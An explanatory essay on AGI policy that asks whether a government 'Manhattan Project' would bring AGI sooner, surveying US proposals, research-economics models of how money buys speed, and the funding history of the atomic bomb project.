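# Would a state crash programme speed up AGI, and what would it do to safety?

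## What a state crash programme for AGI would be

A state crash programme is a government effort that spends heavily, and accepts waste, to reach one technical goal as early as possible. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Since 2024, several people in or close to the US government have called for or predicted a similar effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

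A crash programme differs from a merely large budget because its managers accept waste in order to save time. Normally, a research agency funds an approach, looks at the results and then decides what to fund next. The managers of a crash programme fund several approaches at once, knowing they will abandon most of them, and start building the factory before anyone has finished the design. They usually pay a lot for the time they save.

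Whether more money can speed up a field depends on what the field lacks. A field is short of money when its researchers know the next step but can't pay for it. Astronomers with a finished telescope design and no funds to build it, for example, would get their telescope sooner if someone funded it. A field is short of ideas, or idea-limited, when progress depends on an insight that more money can't reliably buy. Money still pays for more people to look and more guesses to test, but nobody can predict when the insight will come. Most fields lack some of both, and the mix changes as they mature.

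In a centralised project, one state-controlled organisation does a country's most advanced AI development. This is different from a crash programme, though people often confuse the two. A government could run a crash programme without centralising, by giving large sums to five competing companies, or it could centralise AI development in order to slow it down. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. It matters a great deal for AGI because private companies are already spending heavily on the same goal.

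### The proposals

The most official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, and the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to put a "DX Rating" on items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top priority grade in US defence procurement, and suppliers must fill DX orders before commercial ones.

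Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, explained their reasoning to Axios (2025). Kuiken argued that everyone is heading towards AGI and that the United States has to get there first. Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, in Kuiken's view, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it has pulled ahead. Asked about humans losing control of such systems, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks along the way, but preferred that the US government have the capability rather than China's. Schriver was more worried about complacency than about weak regulation. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on who gets there first. If coming second is bad enough, a faster programme is worth having even if it adds some danger.

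The Commission's plan was more modest than the Manhattan Project name suggests. It gave no specific investment strategy, according to Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He defends the comparison by saying that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also contracts with industry. The goal is vague too. In a single sentence, the commissioners defined AGI both as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is higher and might be reached years after the first, so whoever ran the programme would need to know which one counted.

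Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier by different reasoning. Aschenbrenner (2024) offered a forecast as much as a proposal: by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have "some form of government AGI project", with the last stage taking place inside a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified material. In *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected it to be followed by superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, which would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He believed China was still in the race and that American labs guarded their research poorly. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within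 12 to 24 months as a result. He argued that no startup could handle all this, so the national security state would step in.

Aschenbrenner expected the big technology companies to be willing to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each, so in his argument the state mostly contributes security and command rather than money. A reader can therefore accept his forecast of a government project without believing that the project would bring AGI any sooner. His political forecasts have done badly so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard Dubach published on a personal blog, found that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course, but the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence)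 for any such project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it is too early for a final verdict.

Matt Chessen, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a national programme but think the Commission picked the wrong model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), they estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost about the same, roughly 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, and base their case on how the two programmes differed in character. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single device. They argue that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, and that the country that uses it most widely will gain the most from it. Secrecy would also lose the public's trust. They point to nuclear power, which by their count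 has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but is still associated with the bomb. America might also lose a race to build infrastructure, since China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as America.

Their Apollo-style programme has seven aims:

- spreading AI through the economy
- civilian uses such as education and health care
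- research into approaches that companies neglect
- safety and security research
- national data infrastructure
- more electricity
- diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating

The third aim, which concerns research ideas, is the most relevant to speed. Chessen and Martell worry that the industry has bet too heavily on one family of methods, and they want public money to hedge against that. But the whole package is hard to call a crash programme, since a crash programme like Apollo has one goal and a deadline. A government pursuing seven aims, several of them to do with adoption, would be running an industrial policy, which might do a lot of good without bringing AGI forward by even a month.

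### What governments were doing in December 2026

Officials in Washington already use the language of a crash programme. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) cites the remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* as one sign of a nuclear analogy that is leading AI policy astray. On its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website, the White House says that the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. President Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", so in official documents the phrase generally means AI of any kind, and a "Super Intelligence" project need not involve machines that outthink people. The initiatives on the site are AI for science, faster permits for data centres, technology exports and school education.

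The largest of them is the Genesis Mission. Trump's order creating it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose is to speed up the use of AI in scientific discovery. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific datasets, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the target as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

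*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of these and companies only 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), and the biggest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to deliver nuclear plants faster. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first-year total rose to 297 projects. Another $159 million went to 12 teams working on topics such as fusion, enzyme design and particle accelerators.

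This is a science programme that uses AI. It spreads its money across about 300 goals, and much of that money depends on what Congress appropriates each year. Chessen and Martell's comparison implies that a single year of a new Manhattan Project would cost about twenty times the full $5 billion. Zhang recounts that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has already had to rebut reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it. The researchers will get AI models partly from industry partners, which makes the government a customer of the frontier companies rather than a competitor. Some of the order is closer to a crash programme for AGI, though. Trump promised a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and the platform is supposed to support large-scale model training, so a later administration could build on it.

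The Super Intelligence Force is a policy committee with no laboratory of its own. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, religious organisations and others. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) adds that a report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. That report could recommend a crash programme.

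A government could also buy shares in the AI companies, though the appeal of public ownership has more to do with power than with speed. Gibbons describes widespread unease that individual heads of frontier companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. As a shareholder, the state would have a claim on the profits and, with enough votes, a say in those decisions. But ownership doesn't guarantee control. When the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no seat on the board. Buying shares would give a company more to spend on research only if it issued new ones, because the money for existing shares goes to whoever sold them. Even as a way to limit executives' power, public ownership has problems. A government that profits from a company has a reason to regulate it gently, and a controlling stake would move decisions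 from a few executives to a few officials, which is close to what Chessen and Martell fear from a centralised project.

Most American proposals cite China as the reason to hurry, but China's publicly known effort looks more like industrial policy than a sprint for AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China is using state policy and capital to distribute open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An August 2026 USCC paper, covered by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), described a drive to treat data as a national asset, in which the state gathers factory, business and physical-world data that web crawlers can't reach, and companies list datasets on exchanges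 in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Kuiken's top recommendation this time was an American data strategy.

None of that settles whether Beijing also has a concentrated AGI project, and a secret one would be hard to see from outside. Kuiken would act anyway, assuming that China may be further along than it looks. Chessen and Martell worry instead that an American Manhattan Project could start the militarised race it was supposed to win. Much of their disagreement is about how much weight to give each risk.

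### Three designs

"A Manhattan Project for AI" could mean at least three arrangements, and they would not have the same effect on speed or on safety.

| Design | What the state brings | Who runs the research |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy to companies | Money, long contracts, first call on chips and power | Several companies, still competing |
| Pooling of computing power | Authority to combine the companies' machines, perhaps with money on top | A joint body, drawing on the companies' staff |
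| Full state control | Money, command, secrecy | One state-controlled organisation |

The Commission's recommendation is a subsidy, despite its title. Aschenbrenner's forecast of merged labs and a secure facility starts as pooling and moves towards state control. Pooling differs from the other two designs on speed because it combines existing machines without adding new ones. Any gain has to come from larger experiments and from rivals no longer repeating each other's work. Full state control is the only one of the three that amounts to a centralised project, and it would give officials the most power over safety, including the power to waive safety requirements. A real programme might well begin as one design and turn into another.

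Each of them has to be compared, on both speed and safety, with what would happen without a state programme. If companies would have built AGI in 2031 and a state programme builds it in 2030, the programme has saved one year. For safety, the alternative is a group of companies competing with one another, not a laboratory with all the time it needs. These companies effectively police themselves under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in the autumn of 2026.

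## How extra money turns into faster research

If a government multiplies a research budget by ten, the results arrive less than ten times sooner. The money first has to buy inputs, mostly researchers' time, equipment and computing power. Those inputs then have to become effective research effort, which depends on whether the new people can do the work. Finally, the effort has to bring the goal closer. Some of the money is wasted at each step. Economists have measured parts of this waste, but never for anything quite like a crash programme.

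### What the money buys

Extra money can speed up research only if it buys more inputs, rather than the same inputs at higher prices. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, it employs the same number of people as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses growth in research spending as the sum of growth in input prices and growth in input quantity.

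American scientists' pay rises when federal research spending does, Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research money goes on salaries, and training a physicist takes years. When the government suddenly wants more physics, few physicists are free to hire, so it and its contractors bid up the pay of those already working. Goolsbee used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and found the largest effects in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers had little to do with defence and got no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on the research. This makes it more likely that federal money was the cause, since a general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too.

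Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Federal spending also raises the wages that companies without federal money have to pay, so they do less research of their own. For a crash programme, that lost research could matter more than the money wasted on higher wages, because the companies it outbids may be pursuing the same goal.

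These results come from ordinary swings in federal budgets. A crash programme would spend more money faster, leaving less time to train new researchers, so a larger share could easily go to higher wages. Wages matter less in a field that spends heavily on machines, but machines run short too. A chip factory takes years to build, so a sudden large order mostly raises the price of the chips that existing factories can make. The government could avoid bidding for chips by using a priority rating, like the DX rating that the USCC commissioners asked for, but this would take chips from other customers, including AI companies.

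### Getting people to change what they work on

Many of the people a programme hires will come from neighbouring fields and will need to learn new methods before they are useful. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure research productivity, warns that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. An official who divides the budget by the average salary will therefore overestimate how much research it buys.

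The most careful estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues "requests for applications", which reserve money for topics it has chosen. Myers looked at which scientists applied to each request and how similar the request was to their earlier publications. An algorithm scored two texts as similar if they often used the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how much extra money made up for an unfamiliar topic, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist expected to face.

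Scientists needed a lot of extra money to change their research even slightly. They valued staying one standard deviation closer to their old work as much as getting four times as much expected funding, according to the appendix to Myers's article. An early version of the paper put the figure at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) illustrates a change of this size with a researcher who switches from testing a vaccine for one virus in a particular animal to testing a vaccine for a different virus in the same animal. Similarity to their past work affected whether scientists applied far more than money did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic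 Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Part of the reason is that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a specialist's knowledge is less useful on a new problem. Many scientists also prefer the questions they already work on.

Myers's fourfold figure measures what it takes to persuade a scientist to change topic. The grant still pays for research once the scientist has accepted it, so the figure does not mean that research is four times slower. The scientists who sought these grants were also productive enough that their extra output may outweigh the extra cost. In a summary of the working paper, Dinerstein reports that the grants raised publications by 16 to 24 per cent, but that many researchers went back to their old interests when the money ended.

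A crash programme can offer full-time jobs, high pay and a sense of national urgency, whereas the NIH was making offers to independent academics who could simply carry on as before. NIH staff also told Myers that they used the requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics may have been unusually unattractive, which would make redirection look more expensive than it normally is. On the other hand, a scientist who dislikes the military or secrecy may cost more to recruit than anyone in the NIH study. The finding that carries over best is that recruiting is cheaper when people in nearby fields already have the skills a programme needs than when it has to retrain, say, biologists for a distant field.

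### The growth equation

Even a well-staffed programme gets less than proportional progress from its effort. Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model productivity across a whole economy. They have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. A common form is:

rate of progress = θ · A^φ · R^λ

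A is the level the technology has reached, for example how much computation a chip does per dollar. R is research effort per year, after subtracting what is lost to higher prices and inexperience. θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else that affects the field's productivity.

φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help with later ones, as a better microscope helps biologists. If it is negative, researchers have already found the easy things and the rest are harder. Steady percentage growth from constant effort needs φ to equal exactly 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors the figure is well below 1, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so these industries have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. Erdil and colleagues write the same equation for percentage growth and use β, which equals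 1 − φ.

λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty, and it tells us how much of an increase in effort becomes faster progress. It is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 41 per cent faster, and if it is 0, extra effort achieves nothing. Economists call the cause "stepping on toes". Two teams may run the same experiment, or race to the same patent, and the world gets one result for the price of two.

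The equation gives a simple rule for time. Getting from A to a slightly higher level A + dA takes dA ÷ (θ · A^φ · R^λ) years. With constant effort, R is the same at every one of these small steps, so it comes out of the sum:

time to target = (1 ÷ R^λ) × (1 ÷ θ) × ∫ A^(−φ) dA

The integral runs from the starting level to the target, and its value depends on φ but not on R. A programme that multiplies effort by k from start to finish therefore divides the time by k^λ, whatever φ is. People who disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find can still agree on what fraction of the wait a programme would remove, provided they agree on λ.

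The rule fails if progress adds to research effort. AI is an obvious case, because AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the Jones equation, so that an early gain in capability raises the effort available for the next one.

A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows λ very precisely. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled the published estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, and Erdil and colleagues describe the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. But Erdil and colleagues also found that, in many practical cases, no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming λ is zero. This often means that the economist has counted the wrong thing, not that research achieves nothing. For instance, counting the people who write chess programs misses the contribution of faster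 computers for testing them. Most estimates also come from budgets that grew over many years, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when effort jumps tenfold in a year or two.

### A ten-year example

Suppose a field would take ten years to reach its target at its present level of effort, and λ is 0.5. If a government raises effort tenfold, progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2, so the work takes about 3.2 years instead of ten. The government pays ten times as much per year, and roughly three times as much in total, to save just under seven years.

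If half of the enlarged budget only pays for higher wages and prices, effort rises fivefold and the target takes about 4.5 years. That is only 1.3 years longer than if all the money had bought extra effort, because with λ at 0.5 the last units of effort add little. If the loss were closer to the one Goolsbee found, effort would rise roughly sevenfold and the target would take about 3.8 years.

Extra effort often can't shorten every part of the work, although both figures assume it can. A two-year clinical trial lasts two years however many patients enrol, and a team can't design its second experiment until it has seen the results of the first. Suppose steps like these take up four of the ten years. Tenfold effort then shortens only the other six years, to 1.9, for a total of 5.9 years. A hundredfold increase would bring the total down to 4.6 years, and no budget could bring it below four.

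| λ | Tenfold effort | Fivefold effort | Tenfold effort, with four years of fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6 years | 6.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 4.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 0.75 | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |

λ matters less when the schedule includes fixed steps. Moving from the most pessimistic value of λ in the table to the most optimistic cuts the time by more than four and a half years without fixed steps, but by less than three years with them. However, estimates of λ from past data may already be low partly because of such delays, in which case adding fixed steps separately would count the same delays twice.

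The example overstates the time saved in two other ways. First, it assumes that effort jumps on the first day. If hiring and construction take a year, and the field carries on as before in the meantime, the time to reach the target rises from 3.2 years to about 3.8. Second, it assumes that effort would otherwise have stayed flat. If effort was going to double every year anyway, with the target still ten years off, a programme that keeps it at ten times what it would have been starts at the level the field would have reached by itself 3.3 years later. With λ at 0.5, the programme then saves about 3.1 years, less than half of what it saves when effort is flat. The faster a field is growing without the state, the less time a given multiple of effort can save.

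### Surface area and the runway

The equation treats λ as fixed, but a field's λ probably changes as the field matures. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes the change in terms of a problem's surface area, meaning how far the problem divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. A problem with a small surface area may need a handful of very good people to make a chain of theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the last, and hiring thousands of others won't help much. When the surface area is large, researchers have a list of well-defined sub-problems and can give each one to a separate team.

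They argue, for example, that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. No one would have known what to spend the money on. Isotope separation and explosive lenses became engineering problems only after physicists understood what a bomb would involve, and they didn't discover fission until 1938. In terms of the equation, λ was close to zero in 1932 and most of the remaining work had to happen in sequence.

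Levin and Maas call the later stage a runway, when researchers have made the main breakthroughs and know the remaining questions well enough for a large engineering effort to finish the job. A government can then "sprint", which they define very roughly as spending ten to a hundred times as much as existing projects to finish within a few years.

They set out three possibilities for AGI. In 2020 they thought it most likely that a runway would appear eventually, but only after more basic science. Perhaps some essential part of human thinking was still a mystery, and larger versions of existing systems wouldn't supply it. The second possibility was that the field was already on the runway, because existing methods would reach AGI given enough computing power and data. A state could then have got there well ahead of OpenAI just by spending more. The third was that there would never be a runway,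 because AGI might come from one last discovery that is cheap to implement and suddenly makes existing technology much more capable. In that case the surface area would never get large enough for a Manhattan Project to be much use, and nobody could tell that this was the situation until AGI arrived.

Levin and Maas thought AGI research would probably have a "runway", a stage at which a large engineering effort could greatly speed it up, because the bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all came about through such efforts. This is a weak argument, because governments gave those projects large budgets after scientists had worked out roughly what to build. Fields that never reached that point don't appear on the list. A fairer sample would include government programmes that spent heavily and got stuck, such as the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which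 Levin and Maas themselves regard as a crash programme that began too early.

Part of their case that the field wasn't yet on the runway is now weaker. They pointed out that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, someone rich would have been paying for it. Companies now spend heavily on pursuing AGI, so by this test the field looks much more like it is on the runway. The test has a weakness, though, because investors will also pay for AI that sells well today, whether or not it leads to AGI. They also argued that hardly any leading researchers claimed to have a full engineering plan, and a large budget can't substitute for one.

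What counts as a sprint also depends on how much others are spending. A rich country can easily increase a field's budget a hundredfold when that budget is a few hundred million dollars a year, but not when private companies already spend on the scale of a national programme.

### Paying for rival approaches

The managers of a crash programme fund several approaches at once. This saves time in a different way from dividing a known problem into parts, and it helps even when each approach needs only a small team.

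The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel research projects at RAND, which was advising the US Air Force on how to develop new weapons. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that running projects in parallel makes most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which option is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the cost of the whole system. Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 article, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through that article's main example.

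The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40 per cent chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. A poor design takes another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force tests its prototypes at the same time and finishes only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
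|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

A second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding at least one good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves time and more than $10 million in later development. After that, each extra prototype costs more and saves less. The work takes at least 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

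Scherer, who had worked on the same questions in the 1960s, objects that Nelson left out a cheaper option. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it proved poor, and then try another. With up to three attempts in a row, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million and the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once therefore saves about 19 months but costs about $10 million more. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the government values having the fighter early, and a government that believes it is in a race will value that very highly.

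The number of approaches needed rises quickly as each one's chance of success falls. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a sponsor who wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least one works needs 60 projects. The cheapest plan spreads them over six periods, with six started in the first and 17 in the last, so that an early success saves the cost of the rest. A crash programme would start all 60 in the first period.

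All of this depends on the teams' failures being independent. If 60 teams are all missing the same idea, they will probably fail together, so funding all of them gives the sponsor little more chance of success than funding one. Nelson's example also assumes that a cheap test can separate good designs from bad ones. That condition is hard to meet in AI if a new method's value becomes clear only in a very large and expensive training run.

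### Evidence from whole programmes

Goolsbee and Myers each measured one kind of friction. Other economists have studied the overall effects of large sums of public research money, and their findings are more encouraging. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, identified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five major US agencies. They found that increases in non-defence research money raised measures of innovation and made businesses more productive in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210 per cent. Public research can therefore be an excellent investment even though some of the money goes into higher salaries. But these are slow gains in productivity across the business sector. A crash programme has to reach one chosen target soon, and it could fail at that while still producing useful knowledge.

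The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied something much closer to a crash programme. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed research contracts with companies and universities on a far larger scale than the government had ever funded before. Their 2023 article *America, Jump-Started* compared the places and technologies that received many of these contracts with those that received few. Patenting in the heavily funded ones pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead for decades.

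This is good evidence that a sudden, directed burst of money can change what a country invents and where, but much weaker evidence about how much time it saves. Patent counts don't show when radar or a malaria drug would have arrived without the contracts. The officials also chose contractors who were already strong in promising fields, and some of those might have pulled ahead anyway. Besides loosening budgets, the war gave scientists a reason to drop their own projects and guaranteed a customer for anything that worked. A government that offered the same money in peacetime might find it harder to get scientists to change projects, as the NIH did.

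The medical contracts show most clearly how the money helped. The office's Committee on Medical Research mainly paid for work on specific, urgent problems, and it supported that work from the laboratory through clinical trials to manufacturing. The results included blood substitutes, malaria treatments and the mass production of penicillin. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin more than a decade earlier, in 1928, and researchers in Oxford had shown that it could cure infections before the committee took an interest. The remaining problem was making enough of it, which many laboratories and factories could work on at once.

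## Why money bought speed in the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Levin and Maas based their idea of a runway largely on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. They loosely describe a sprint as an effort that shortens ten or more years of work to about three and a half, like the Manhattan Project, or to eight at most, like Apollo. If they are right, scientists should have settled the main ideas before the big budgets were approved, and the money should have sped up most of the remaining work. Both programmes fit this description fairly well, but some important ideas came after the money, and some of the saved time came from decisions that cost almost nothing.

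*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, compares the costs of the two programmes on the same basis. The last row of the table covers the period from September 1942 to the first atomic test in July 1945 for the Manhattan Project, and from President Kennedy's speech in May 1961 to the first Moon landing in July 1969 for Apollo.

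| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion (1942–46) | $19.4 billion (1960–73) |
| Total cost, in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Time from full commitment to success | just under 3 years | just over 8 years |

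Chessen and Martell's figure of 0.4 per cent of GDP a year therefore describes the most expensive year of each programme, and an average year cost much less. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that half of the bomb money went out in 1944 alone, and that the whole effort up to the end of the war cost about 0.75 per cent of a single year's GDP. (The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, but Ord and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* both put it in 1944, when construction was at its height.)

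### What physicists knew before the money came

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out the basic theory. By April 1939 a French team had published measurements showing that each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, which meant a chain reaction was possible in principle.

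Nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. The useful kind, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is extremely laborious. Ord recounts that a French physicist estimated 44 tons in 1939. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb using nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons would need only a pound or two. Their calculation cost practically nothing, and although the result was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), a government could now imagine building a bomb.

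The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check whether a uranium bomb could be built. Its members began "with more skepticism than belief", by their own account, but concluded in their 1941 report that the bomb was "practicable". They proposed a factory costing £5 million, or $20 million, and expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 if nothing unforeseen went wrong. They also warned that no one could test the main principle on a small scale, because any amount of uranium-235 below the critical mass will not explode.

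American officials were slow to act. In May 1941 a review committee considered whether the work deserved "larger funds", and Compton recommended six months of intensified effort in *Report of the Uranium Committee*. The head of the US programme left the MAUD report in his files, unseen by his scientists, until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. By Ord's count, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge, and $1.8 billion in the next three years.

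Levin and Maas would predict this order of events, with a cheap insight first and a huge budget afterwards. But the science was less settled than the word "runway" suggests. In October 1942 Groves asked physicists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was. They told him it was right to within a factor of ten, so if they said a hundred pounds of plutonium, the true figure might be anywhere from ten pounds to a thousand. FAS's *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the official history of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, says that in April 1943 physicists still had no experimental confirmation that a bomb would work. They had never measured how many neutrons came out when a fast neutron, rather than a slow one, split an atom.

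### Paying for every route at once

By the spring of 1942 the Americans had four ways to make bomb material. They could separate uranium-235 with magnets, by forcing uranium gas through a very fine barrier (gaseous diffusion), or by spinning the gas in a centrifuge. They could also use a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that would also sustain a chain reaction and that chemists could separate far more easily. The scientific leaders met in May and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible because they couldn't tell which was best, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, worried that if they dropped a method then, they might unknowingly be choosing a slower one.

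In November they cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three straight to full-scale factories, without pilot plants. No one had yet run a reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction about three weeks later. Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, compares designing the main plutonium plant to designing a great hydroelectric dam after seeing only a much smaller generator of a quite different type.

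The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, known as K-25, was a bigger gamble. Its barrier needed millions of microscopic holes and had to survive a corrosive gas, and nobody could yet make one that worked. Groves started building anyway in June 1943. Workers had finished a third of the plant before researchers solved the barrier problem, the Nuclear Museum reports. The plant cost about $512 million in the end, more than a quarter of the project's total spending.

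Money saved time by removing the wait between steps. Groves developed the barrier, the pilot plant and the full-scale plant at the same time, where a cautious manager would have finished each before starting the next. He accepted that he might have to tear down some of what he built. Most of the budget went this way. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 80 per cent of the money paid for plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4 per cent for Los Alamos.

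Running several routes also protected the schedule, because the differences between them were hard to judge in advance. According to a Department of Energy history, the magnetic separators could start producing once the first units were in place, while the whole diffusion plant had to be complete before it could yield enough for one bomb. A planner looking only at cost per kilogram would have chosen diffusion and waited a long time for any output.

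Even so, by the spring of 1944 no method was enriching uranium well enough. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the managers solved this problem. In June Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested adding a fourth process, thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected early on but the Navy had continued on its own. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but enough to give the other plants better starting material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the magnetic separators.

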